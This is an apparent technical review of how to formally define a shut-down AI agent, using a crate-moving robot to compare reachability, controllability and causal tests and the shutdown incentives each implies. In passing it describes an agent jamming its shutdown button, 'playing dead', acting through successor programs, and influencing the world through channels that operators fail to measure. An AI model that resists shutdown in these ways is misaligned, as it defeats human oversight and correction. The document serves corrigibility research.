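# When an AI's actions stop mattering: formal definitions of a disabled agent and the shutdown incentives each implies

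## What has to be defined before asking whether an AI would avoid shutdown

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators tell it to, does nothing to prevent or provoke that instruction, and otherwise does its work competently. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) described the problem using an agent with a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) and a shutdown button that its programmers may press. They argued that, for almost any utility function, the agent can reach a higher number if it keeps operating, so it has a reason to keep the programmers from pressing the button. A capable agent might disable the shutdown code, block the button, manipulate the programmers, or build new agents without a button.

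An agent that has stopped cannot achieve its objective, whatever that is, so it can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that staying on can serve one goal while damaging the rest. A request to stop should also make the agent think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. These objections concern what the agent values and expects, and they can make its reason to stay on stronger or weaker, or turn it into a reason to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and found that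 seven current models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the setting.

In principle, we can calculate whether a particular agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. We compare the future in which it keeps working with the future in which it is off. Standard theory describes the first future, but the second depends on how we define being off. Researchers have modelled it as a single state the agent never leaves, as the end of the agent's rewards, and as the loss of its influence on a world that carries on.

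### States, actions, rewards and value

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) define an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each such move, and a discount factor. A small robot that looks after crates in a storeroom can illustrate all five.

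A state is a complete description of the situation within the model. The crates can stand in four arrangements, numbered 1 to 4, so the working robot has four states. An action is what the agent does at one step. Here, the robot's controller issues one of eight commands. Commands 1 to 4 put the crates into the arrangement with the same number within the step, and commands 5 to 8 leave them as they are. The transition probabilities are all zero or one in this example. If the robot dropped a crate one time in ten, command 4 might lead to arrangement 4 with probability 0.9. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

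A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation, for instance "issue command 4 whatever the arrangement". The reward is a number that scores each step. In the storeroom, it depends only on the crates' arrangement at the end of the step: 1 for arrangement 1, 2 for arrangement 2, 3 for arrangement 3 and 8 for arrangement 4. The discount factor, usually written γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = ½, a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. This is a steep discount, but it keeps the sums short enough to do by hand.

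The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

value = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. A robot that always holds arrangement 3 gets 3 + 1½ + ¾ + …, which comes to 6. One that always holds arrangement 4 gets 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which comes to 16. No policy beats 16, because no step can yield more than 8.

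### Causal diagrams and interventions

An MDP describes what happens under a policy. Questions about influence, such as whether the crates would have stood differently if the robot had acted differently, are easier to put in a causal diagram, which draws variables as points and direct influences as arrows. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that picks posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks, so arrows run from posts to opinions and from both to clicks. The diagram is based on a structural causal model, which gives each variable except the decision a function that fixes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a random term for everything the model leaves out. The agent's policy supplies the function for the decision.

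An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function that determines the variable X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Suppose the system normally shows political posts to people who already follow politics. Comparing users who saw such posts with users who did not would mix up the effect of the posts with the effect of prior interest. Under do(posts = political), every user gets political posts whatever the system would have picked, so any resulting change in opinions or clicks comes from the posts.

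The same tools can isolate one route of influence. Everitt and colleagues consider how often a user would click on the ordinary posts if the user held the opinions that some other posts would have produced. Any change in clicks then comes only through the user's opinions. This matters for shutdown because an agent may lose one route of influence and keep another. For example, a command might no longer move any crates but still change the robot's own memory.

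An MDP unrolled over time is a causal diagram, with arrows into each state from the previous state and the previous action. For the robot, do(A=4) means that somebody sets the command to 4, whatever the policy would have chosen. An action has causal influence on later variables if they depend on interventions of this kind.

### The incentive is a subtraction with one term missing

The shutdown-avoidance incentive is the difference between two values:

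incentive = best expected value if the agent stays active − expected value if it is disabled

An agent is disabled when its further actions make no difference, in whatever sense a given definition attaches to "difference". Its shutdown incentive is the value to the agent of staying on minus the value of being disabled. If the result is positive, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown; if it is negative, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown; and if it is zero, the agent is indifferent. The agent's stated purpose does not determine the sign. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that people want to shut down, but that earns reward merely for taking steps toward shutdown. Such an agent may do best by staying on and collecting those rewards indefinitely.

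For the storeroom robot, the first term is 16. The model does not yet determine the second term, because it describes only a robot whose commands work. The incentive therefore depends on how the modeller defines being off, even if the working robot, its rewards and its discount factor stay the same. If no reward counts once the robot is off, the second term is 0 and the incentive is 16. If the crates stay in arrangement 1 and their reward still counts, the second term is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and the incentive is 14. If their reward still counts and a program the robot started earlier keeps them in arrangement 4, the second term is 16 and the incentive is 0.

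Differences of this size can reverse what the agent does. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will give up some value to make the button press less likely if the utility of shutting down is low enough. Suppose the robot's operator will press the button with probability one half, and jamming the button lowers the value by 1 but rules out the press. Jamming yields 16 − 1 = 15. Leaving the button alone yields ½ × 16 + ½ × D, where D is the value of being disabled. Jamming is therefore better whenever D is below 14, so the best policy is to jam the button if D is 0 or 2 and to leave it alone if D is 16. Soares and colleagues also prove that the agent will give up value to bring about the press if the utility of shutting down is high enough. Thorstad reports a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that reaches a similar conclusion from preferences between what follows a press and what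 follows no press.

Some models set the missing term by assumption. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, a robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. They give being off a score of 0, "without loss of generality". This is harmless within the game, because adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice, so any one outcome can be set to 0. But it relies on "off" being a single outcome with the same score however the robot gets there. The three storerooms above have different scores, and setting them all to 0 would erase those differences.

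A modeller who doesn't specify a value for being shut down has in effect set it to zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for a value-maximising agent, an end to the stream of observations and rewards is equivalent to entering a permanent "death-state" with a reward of 0.

### What researchers have said about being "off"

Soares and colleagues' proofs assume a ready-made utility function that favours shutdown. In a footnote, they call this assumption unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer and has hardly affected the outside world can shut down by saving itself to disk and turning off the power. Shutdown is harder to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If its heavy machinery halts at once, people nearby may be in danger, but if it takes the building down first, parts of the agent must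 stay active for hours or days. They concluded that defining shutdown for sufficiently intelligent agents is "quite complicated".

Eight years later, Carey and Everitt (2023) wrote in *Human Control* that the question had still received only "limited attention", and cited Martin and colleagues as having addressed it. They noted that pulling the plug may be dangerous when the system runs an electricity network, and useless when the system has handed its work to other agents. Ideally, the agent should "cease its influence on the world" and return control responsibly to the user. Their formal model has a variable that records whether the system and any subagents have shut down, but does not specify what makes that variable true.

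An agent can stop acting without handing control back to anyone, as when a controller drops out of a power network without warning. Its influence can also continue after it stops, since crates stay where a robot stacked them. A usable definition of a disabled agent therefore has to be about its further actions, and the lasting effects of its earlier ones need separate treatment.

Gunter and colleagues let the modeller decide what counts as shutdown. They represent it as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. These could be states in which the agent has switched itself off, turned control over to people for the rest of the run, shut down within five minutes of deployment, or shut down without creating remote subagents, though they grant that subagents may be hard to quantify in practice. This flexibility is useful, but small errors in choosing the set can have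 serious consequences. In one of their examples, a state for "playing dead" closely resembles a safe state, but the agent can leave it. An arbitrarily small change to the MDP that introduces such a state can turn an agent that reliably shuts down into one that never does.

### One robot in five conditions

The storeroom robot can stop in several ways that people would all call "off". The table lists four of them alongside normal operation.

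| Condition | What the robot's commands do | What the outside world does |
|---|---|---|
| WORKING | Put the crates into any of the four arrangements and keep them there | Stays as the robot leaves it |
| FROZEN | Nothing: there is one absorbing state, and every command leads back to it | Stays in arrangement 1 |
| UNPLUGGED | Nothing: the motors have no power | Cycles through arrangements 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1 |
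| SEALED | Move the robot freely among eight internal states | Stays in arrangement 1 |
| SUCCEEDED | Nothing: the motors have no power | Stays in the arrangement the robot chose, because a program it launched keeps it there |

The controller has the same eight commands in every condition, so it always makes sense to ask whether a different command would have changed anything. Rewards always come only from the crates, at the rates given earlier, and the modeller decides whether they still count for a disabled robot. Counting starts at the first step in the condition. In UNPLUGGED, other workers move the crates, and the cycle starts at arrangement 1. In SEALED, each command selects one of the eight internal states, which can represent settings of the robot's memory; the other conditions ignore the memory. In SUCCEEDED, the robot chose arrangement 4, the most rewarding, before it lost power.

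FROZEN is the textbook case and matches what *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls a terminal state, meaning a state that every action leads back to. UNPLUGGED is not terminal, because the storeroom keeps changing, although the robot has no more control over the crates than it has in FROZEN. A SEALED robot has no control over the crates at all, yet it can move among twice as many states as it could while WORKING. In SUCCEEDED, no further command matters, but an earlier one still determines how the crates are arranged. The program is a successor, meaning a copy, subagent or other process that the agent started and that keeps acting after the agent is disabled.

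### The order of work

It takes six steps to get from the word "disabled" to a number for the shutdown incentive. Their order matters because later steps use the results of earlier ones.

1. Choose a test for "no difference". One family of tests looks at which states the agent can still reach or control, another at whether changing its actions would change anything. UNPLUGGED is a case on which they can disagree.
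2. Choose what the actions must stop affecting. If only the crates count, a SEALED robot is disabled. If its own memory counts as well, it is still active.
3. Set a threshold. A physical machine that has stopped work may still warm the room or draw a little current, and a demand for exactly zero influence might never let anything count as disabled.
4. Value the disabled condition, either by stipulating a number or by working out which rewards still count and what they add up to.
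5. Account for successors: decide whether a robot whose program still holds the crates in place is disabled, or has only moved its work elsewhere.
6. Derive the incentive, by subtracting the value of the disabled condition from the best value the agent can get by staying active.

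## Test which states the agent can still reach or control

The simplest test for a disabled agent is to list the states it can still bring about. This requires only the MDP's transition probabilities, so a modeller can do it before assigning a value to being disabled. A robot that can still put crates into any of four arrangements counts as active, but it would count as disabled if it could reach only one state.

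### Counting reachable states

The reachable set of a state s contains every state that some policy can bring about from s, with positive probability, at some later step:

reachable set of s = all states s′ such that, for some policy and some t ≥ 1, P(state at step t is s′, starting from s) > 0

We can compute the set of states reachable from s by listing every state that some action can lead to from s, doing the same from each state on the list, and stopping when a round adds nothing new. This procedure always stops in a finite MDP.

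A WORKING robot reaches four crate arrangements, because commands 1 to 4 produce one each. A FROZEN robot reaches one. But an UNPLUGGED robot also reaches four, because other workers move the crates through the whole cycle. The UNPLUGGED robot appears to have as many options as the WORKING one because the definition counts every state that comes about under some policy, even if that state would come about under every other policy too.

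The corrected test compares the states that different policies can produce at the same time step. At step 3 of UNPLUGGED, the crates are in arrangement 3 whatever the robot has commanded, so only one state is reachable then. Every other step also has only one reachable state.

| Condition | Arrangements reachable at some time | Arrangements reachable at step 3 | States reachable at step 3 if memory counts |
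|---|---|---|---|
| WORKING | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| FROZEN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UNPLUGGED | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| SEALED | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| SUCCEEDED | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Including the robot's memory changes the count at step 3 only for SEALED, which rises from one state to eight. SUCCEEDED gets the same count as FROZEN because the test covers only further actions, and the robot had already chosen arrangement 4.

The test must cover more than one time step, because an action may take several steps to have an effect. In a deterministic model with n states, checking the first n steps is sufficient. If the set of reachable states has one member at each of those steps, the model must have returned by step n to a state it had already visited, and it will repeat the same loop forever.

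Chance causes a further problem, because a list of possible states can overstate or understate the robot's influence. Suppose the other workers put the crates into a random arrangement at each step, with probability ¼ for each. All four arrangements are now possible at step 3, although the robot still has no power. Now suppose that every arrangement always remains possible, but the robot can raise the probability of arrangement 4 from 10% to 90%. The robot has a great deal of influence, but its reachable set is the same under every policy. In a random world, the modeller therefore has to compare the probabilities that different policies produce.

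### Kalman's rank test

Temperatures, speeds and voltages vary continuously, so nobody can list their states one by one. Control engineers often describe such systems with a linear model:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is a column of n numbers describing the system at step t, and u(t) is the input the controller chooses. The matrix A gives the changes that happen without any input, and B gives the immediate effect of the input. Gilbert (1963) quotes the engineer Rudolf Kalman's definition, under which a system is controllable if some input can take it from any initial state to any desired state in finite time.

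Applying the equation k times gives

x(k) = Aᵏx(0) + Aᵏ⁻¹B u(0) + … + AB u(k−2) + B u(k−1)

The first term is the state the system would have reached with no input, and the other terms are everything the inputs add. Separating them avoids crediting the agent with changes that would have happened anyway. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese show that the states reachable from zero in k steps are exactly the linear combinations of the columns of B, AB, …, Aᵏ⁻¹B. This extends the fixed-time count to continuous quantities.

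The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns span. The test is then:

the input can reach every state if and only if rank [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

*Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems* (Żak, 2010) proves that the list can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹B. Each further block raises the rank by at least one until the rank stops rising, and after that it never rises again. A state that the input cannot reach from zero in n steps therefore cannot be reached from zero in more steps either.

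Consider a SEALED robot whose processor warms its casing. Let the first number be the temperature of the storeroom and the second the temperature of the casing, both measured as differences from normal. The input is the processor's power, above or below its usual level. With perfect insulation, the model might be

A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]], B = [0, 1]

where each inner bracket of A is a row. Written out, the storeroom's next temperature is 0.9 times its present one, and the casing's next temperature is half its present one plus the input. Multiplying gives AB = [0, 0.5]. The matrix [B, AB] has the row (0, 0) for the storeroom and the row (1, 0.5) for the casing, so its rank is 1. The robot can bring its casing to any temperature but never changes the room, which drifts back to normal by a tenth of the difference at each step.

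Now let the insulation leak a little, and change the upper-right entry of A from 0 to 0.1. A tenth of the casing's temperature now enters the storeroom at each step. AB becomes [0.1, 0.5], the rows are (0, 0.1) and (1, 0.5), and the rank is 2. If both temperatures start at zero and the robot applies one unit of power at the first step only, the pair (storeroom, casing) goes as follows:

- after one step: (0, 1)
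- after two steps: (0.1, 0.5)
- after three steps: (0.14, 0.25)

After one step the storeroom is at zero whatever the input was, so a one-step test would wrongly classify the robot as disabled.

The rank also depends on the direction of the leak. If the 0.1 goes in the lower-left corner of A instead, the room warms the casing but the casing does not warm the room, and the rank falls back to 1. The world can therefore still affect an agent that can no longer affect it. Dahleh and colleagues show that every system without full rank has this one-way structure. In suitable coordinates, one part of the system may affect the other, but neither the input nor the other part affects it.

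An operator can also miss the leak by measuring the wrong thing. If the operator varies the power and records only the casing's temperature, the records from the insulated robot and the leaky robot are identical, because the casing obeys the same equation in both. Kalman (1963), *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, shows more generally that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. A clean record of commands and readings is good evidence that the agent is disabled only if the readings cover the things the agent must not affect.

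Low rank does not by itself mean that the agent is disabled, either. Dahleh and colleagues give an example in which the same input is added to two quantities, so that A = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and B = [1, 1]. Starting from zero, the two quantities always stay equal, and the rank is 1. If one of them is the outside world, the agent can still move it by any amount, though not independently of the other. A test of disablement can instead use the row of [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] that belongs to the outside world. The input affects the outside world if any entry in that row is nonzero, and never does if all of them are zero.

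The theory assumes that inputs can be any size. Suppose instead that the leaky robot's power stays within one unit of normal. Its casing and the storeroom then both stay within 2 degrees of normal. If the leak were 0.000001 instead of 0.1, the storeroom would stay within 0.00002 degrees of normal, but the rank would still be 2. Rank shows whether the robot can control both temperatures, but not how far it can move them. To measure that, researchers use quantities such as empowerment, which *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) connects to the same matrices.

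### Reaching a state from zero and going to zero

*Controllability, Observability and Stability of Discrete Time Systems*, a course by the Indian teaching programme NPTEL, lists three definitions of "controllable" in use, and the difference matters for a disabled agent. The input can take (1) any state to any state, (2) any state to zero, or (3) zero to any state. Dahleh and colleagues call the third reachability. All three agree in continuous time, but in discrete time the second can hold where the other two fail.

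The extreme case has no input at all:

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], B = [0, 0]

At each step, the second number moves into the first place and a zero replaces it in the second. For example, (3, 7) goes to (7, 0) and then to (0, 0). Every initial state reaches zero within two steps whatever the input, so the system is controllable in the sense of "any state to zero". But B is zero, so the agent's input has no effect, and the only state reachable from zero is zero itself.

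The formal condition has the same gap. Żak proves that inputs can bring every state to zero exactly when the range of Aⁿ, the set of states Aⁿ can produce, lies inside the range of [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]. Here A² is the zero matrix and both ranges contain only the zero state, so the condition holds. Żak gives an example with the same kind of A and a working input, and notes that the controller can bring the system to zero by doing nothing. The senses agree again whenever A is invertible, meaning the world's own motion never merges two different states.

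The four examples with two quantities cover every combination of the two properties. The outside world is the first quantity in each.

| A | B | Rank | Can every state go to zero in finitely many steps? | Can the input affect the outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] | [0, 1] | 1 | No | No |
| [[0.9, 0.1], [0, 0.5]] | [0, 1] | 2 | Yes | Yes, after two steps |
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [1, 1] | 1 | No | Yes, after one step |
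| [[0, 1], [0, 0]] | [0, 0] | 0 | Yes | No |

A modeller who defines "disabled" as "not controllable", in the sense of "cannot be taken to zero", would wrongly classify the agent in the last row as active and the agent in the third row as disabled.

### Ending in a safe state

Gunter and colleagues use reachability as a criterion for not resisting shutdown. They call a policy "bounded time safe" if, from every state, it enters the set of safe states with probability 1 after finitely many steps. In their graded version, a whole MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose value is within ε of optimal takes at most N steps, on average, to enter the safe set. This criterion describes what every nearly optimal policy does, whereas an ordinary reachable set describes what some policy could do.

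Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can meet the criterion and still resist shutdown for a while. Suppose the storeroom robot jams its button every time the operator reaches for it, but at each step its motors have a 1% chance of failing for good, which puts it in FROZEN. If FROZEN is the safe set, the robot enters it after 100 steps on average, so it is safe for N = 100 even though it blocks every shutdown request until then. They also note that adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every transition makes any MDP safe in their sense, and that nobody would accept this as a solution. Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability is stricter because it requires the agent to shut down whenever the request comes and not to prevent a warranted request.

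Entering the safe set also doesn't determine what kind of "off" the agent is in. The set is absorbing, so the agent cannot leave it, but the state may still change within it. The eight SEALED states form such a set, and so do the four UNPLUGGED states. Two versions of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) model "off" differently. The 2025 version opens with a model in which switching off leads to one absorbing null state with reward 0, like FROZEN. The version published in February 2026 splits the state of the one-round game into the environment and an on/off setting for the agent. Once the setting is "off" it stays off, while the environment continues to change, as in UNPLUGGED.

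The "playing dead" state described earlier can be mistaken for part of an absorbing set. In the construction by Gunter and colleagues, one action in that state has a small probability δ of returning the agent to normal operation, and all the others leave it where it is. If δ is 0.001, an agent that keeps trying that action will take about a thousand steps on average to get out, so an observer who watched for a hundred steps would usually not see it leave. A full search of the model would find the exit, because the reachable set contains it from the start. To prove that safety survives small changes to an MDP, Gunter and colleagues have to assume that no state outside the safe set resembles a safe state too closely. Under that assumption, any sufficiently similar MDP is (N+1, ε/2)-safe.

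### Losing access to one's own destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses reachability to define a disabled agent directly. It calls an agent incapacitated when its own destruction has become inaccessible to it, meaning that the agent can no longer bring it about through its own actions. A capable agent in the real world has many ways to destroy itself, so an agent with none left has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

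Their setting is more general than an MDP. The environment may depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and the only restriction is that a computer could calculate its probabilities. In that setting, an event E is accessible infinitely often if four things exist:

- a computable policy that aims at E
- a recognisable kind of situation that occurs infinitely often
- a number of steps k
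- a probability ε above zero

such that following the policy for k steps from any of those situations makes E happen with probability greater than ε. If no such combination exists, E "becomes inaccessible". Roughly, after some point there is never again a recognisable opportunity with even a fixed small chance of bringing E about.

The theorem concerns strongly asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in every computable environment, the value the agent obtains approaches the best value available from its current position. The theorem also requires the "No Heaven" assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and colleagues scale value so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. In the storeroom, the assumption fails if we divide the crate rewards by 8, because arrangement 4 then yields 1 at every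 step, but it holds if we divide them by 10, because the best value is then 0.8.

Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event E, with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

The proof rests on a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent tries every computable policy, for any number of steps, infinitely often. Suppose instead that it tried some policy only finitely many times in some recurring kind of situation. Then there is a second computable environment that matches the true one exactly up to that number of trials, but gives the maximum reward forever after one more. The agent can't distinguish the two environments without making the extra trial. If it never does, its value in the second environment falls below the achievable value of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely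 often, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

The theorem follows because, if destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent will follow the destructive policy infinitely often, and each separate trial destroys it with probability at least ε. The chance of surviving m trials is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows. With ε = 1%, it is below 1% after 500 trials. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose value approaches the best possible value only on average over time.

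The theorem does not apply to every capable agent. AIXI, an idealised agent that averages over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Asymptotic optimality also does not prevent the harm, because it compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. An agent in a trap where nothing helps still meets the standard, since every policy there is equally good.

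Incapacitation has two weaknesses as a general definition of a disabled agent. Cohen and colleagues point out the first in a footnote, where they note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself. None of the storeroom robot's eight commands damages it either, so by this definition even a WORKING robot is incapacitated. The definition fits agents for which self-destruction is one ability among many, but it gives the wrong answer for a narrow machine or for a powerful one that somebody has carefully prevented from destroying itself.

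The other weakness, which also spoiled the first count of the storeroom's states, is that the formal condition depends on how probable E is under some policy, without comparing that to its probability under other policies. Suppose an UNPLUGGED robot stands in a corner where, at each step, a forklift has a 1% chance of crushing it. Its destruction is formally accessible under every policy, so the robot counts as not incapacitated even though its commands do nothing. The theorem still holds, because it only states that the event happens or becomes inaccessible, but "not incapacitated" is poor evidence of influence.

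Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. They suggest it could mean either that all future rewards are 0 or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions, and their theorem holds for both readings. The second reading also defines a disabled agent, and an UNPLUGGED robot whose commands produce no observations satisfies it.

### Dead-ends: one outcome out of reach

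Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, has a related concept called a "dead-end" state. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes these as states from which an agent keeps acting for some time but reaches an undesired final state whatever it does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) adds the assumption that failure follows within a bounded number of steps.

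In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to intensive-care patients with sepsis. They looked for dead-ends, states from which death was certain under every possible sequence of treatments. They used an MDP with a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final state, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. The best value of an action is then minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome, and a state is a dead-end if and only if every action in it has a value of exactly −1. From hospital records, they concluded that dead-ends exist and that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival.

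A doctor at a dead-end can do nothing to change whether the patient survives, but can still change other things, such as how much pain the patient is in. An agent at a dead-end is thus only partly disabled: it has lost influence over one chosen outcome, but may still influence the rest of the state.

Even for that one outcome, the test detects only guaranteed failure. If the storeroom robot's task in UNPLUGGED is to have the crates in arrangement 4 at step 10, it is at a dead-end, because the crates will be in arrangement 2 at that step whatever it commands. If the deadline is step 12, the crates will be in arrangement 4 and the robot will succeed whatever it commands. If the workers instead move the crates at random, it succeeds with probability ¼ under every policy. The robot has no influence in either of these last two cases, but it is not at a dead-end. Detecting lost influence over an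 outcome requires comparing the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy can give it. The agent has no influence over the outcome whenever the two are equal, and a dead-end is the special case in which both probabilities of success are 0.

The same comparison separates dead-ends from what Fatemi and colleagues call rescue states. From a rescue state, some sequence of choices leads to the good outcome with probability 1, but other choices may prevent it. The highest probability of success is therefore 1 and the lowest may be 0, so the agent's actions can make the largest possible difference.

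### Whether a program can check the condition for all time

In a finite MDP with known probabilities, a computer can always determine whether an agent is disabled for good, and for the storeroom robot this takes only a moment. The computer lists the reachable states and checks whether all actions have the same transition probabilities within each state. If they do, no policy can ever change the course of the whole system, but if the probabilities differ in even one reachable state, some policy can.

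No program can correctly determine, for every pair of agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. This result applies when the agent or its environment can include a general-purpose computer with no limit on memory or time. Nayebi proves it using the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, which no program can solve in general. Given any program P, Nayebi constructs an agent that violates corrigibility if P finishes and otherwise idles. A program that could reliably check such agents could therefore also solve the halting problem.

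The same construction applies to disablement. Suppose a computer will restore an UNPLUGGED robot's power when program P finishes. The robot is permanently disabled if and only if P never finishes, so no method can decide for every P whether the robot's commands will ever matter again. Watching P run doesn't settle the question either, because a program that has run for a year may finish tomorrow.

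The difficulty applies directly to agents that run code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study a language model connected to a computing device, which is how developers build current AI agents. Their basic example is an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Deciding whether the agent is safe again means deciding whether the first program finishes. They also prove that, for any algorithm that always labels agents safe or unsafe, there is an agent it mislabels on every input.

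These theorems rule out a single method that works for all agents, but we can still verify particular agents, and a robot in FROZEN is easy to verify. Real machines have finite memory, and operators usually care about a limited period. These bounds make the question decidable, but answering it can still take a lot of computation. Franco and Gershenson prove that, with limits on context, values and running time, deciding safety is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for problems this hard.

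Nayebi is more optimistic about short periods, and describes a "decidable island" on which a checker can determine, in randomised polynomial time, whether the probability of a violation within a chosen number of steps is zero. This claim is too strong if it means exactly zero. An agent could randomly assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula, and misbehave only if the assignment makes the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no assignment works, and nobody knows how to decide that efficiently for every formula. If the formula had a hundred variables and only one assignment worked, the agent would misbehave once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs, and no feasible number of trials would reveal it. Sampling can support the weaker conclusion that a violation within the period is unlikely. For a robot that is supposed to be off, this would mean that its commands will probably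 make no difference before a stated date.

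## Test whether changing the actions would change anything

Causal tests check whether the robot's actions affect the outcome, which a list of reachable arrangements doesn't show. They do this by comparing the outcome under do(A=a) for different actions a.

### Three causal tests

Let Y be the outcome that the agent must not affect, such as the arrangement of the crates. "The agent's actions make no difference to Y" can then mean at least three things:

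- Path test: the causal diagram has no directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forwards, from any later action to Y.
- Distribution test: Y has the same probabilities under do(A=a) for every action a.
- Case test: in the case at hand, with every chance event as it actually turned out, Y would have been the same under every action.

The path test is the strictest. If no chain of arrows leads from the action to Y, the action plays no part in calculating Y, so the other two tests must also show no difference. But those two tests can show no difference even when a path exists. Suppose one command pushes a crate forward and also starts a conveyor that brings it back. Two paths lead from the command to the crate's final position, but their effects cancel, so the command doesn't change where the crate ends up.

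The case test is the loosest in that it covers only one case, but an agent can pass either it or the distribution test and fail the other. Suppose the robot has power on half of all days, at random, and the crates stay in arrangement 1 when it doesn't. Command 4 then produces arrangement 4 with probability ½ and command 1 never does, so the robot fails the distribution test. On a day without power, though, no command would have changed anything, so the robot passes the case test. An agent can also pass the distribution test and fail the case test, which is more troublesome for anyone checking that an agent is disabled.

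### A lamp with two switches

Suppose the storeroom has a lamp with two switches, like the ones at the top and bottom of a staircase. The robot sets one switch, A, and a worker has set the other, N, by tossing a fair coin. Writing 1 for "up" or "on" and 0 for "down" or "off", the lamp follows the rule

Y = A xor N

where xor gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal.

| Robot's switch | Lamp if N = 0 | Lamp if N = 1 | Probability that the lamp is on |
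|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=0) | off | on | ½ |
| do(A=1) | on | off | ½ |

The robot passes the distribution test because the lamp is on half the time at either setting of the robot's switch, but it fails the case test because flipping the switch always flips the lamp.

If the robot can see N before it acts, it fully controls the lamp. It can always turn the lamp on by setting A to the opposite of N, or off by setting A equal to N. The distribution test missed this because it compared only fixed actions. A policy can make the action depend on what the agent has observed, so the test has to compare policies.

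The robot doesn't need to see the worker's switch. Suppose that switch stays where it is, and the robot acts twice and looks at the lamp in between. Every fixed pair of commands leaves the lamp on with probability ½. But a robot that flips its switch only when it sees the lamp is off will always finish with the lamp on.

If the worker instead tosses a new coin at every step and the robot never sees the result in time to act on it, the lamp is on with probability ½ under every policy. Comparing these probabilities is enough to work out an incentive, because expected reward depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes that carry reward. If no policy can change those probabilities, no policy is better than another. The case test is more useful for deciding whether the robot was responsible for a particular outcome.

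Experiments may also be unable to settle the case test. With a new hidden coin at every step, a lamp that ignores the robot's switch (Y = N) produces the same records as one that follows Y = A xor N. The robot never makes a difference to the first lamp and always makes a difference to the second. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives a less extreme example with a sprinkler and a lawn. The following version adjusts the probabilities so that the two models match exactly:

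- In one model, nine lawns in ten are healthy only if someone waters them, and one in ten is healthy only if nobody does.
- In the other, eight lawns in ten are healthy only if someone waters them, one is healthy regardless, and one never is.

Both models predict that 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off. But the sprinkler affects every lawn in the first model and only 80% of them in the second. Carey notes that critics object to quantities like the share of lawns affected, because estimating them takes assumptions that no experiment could check. The distribution test therefore gives an operator more reliable evidence that an agent is disabled, as long as it covers policies that respond to observations.

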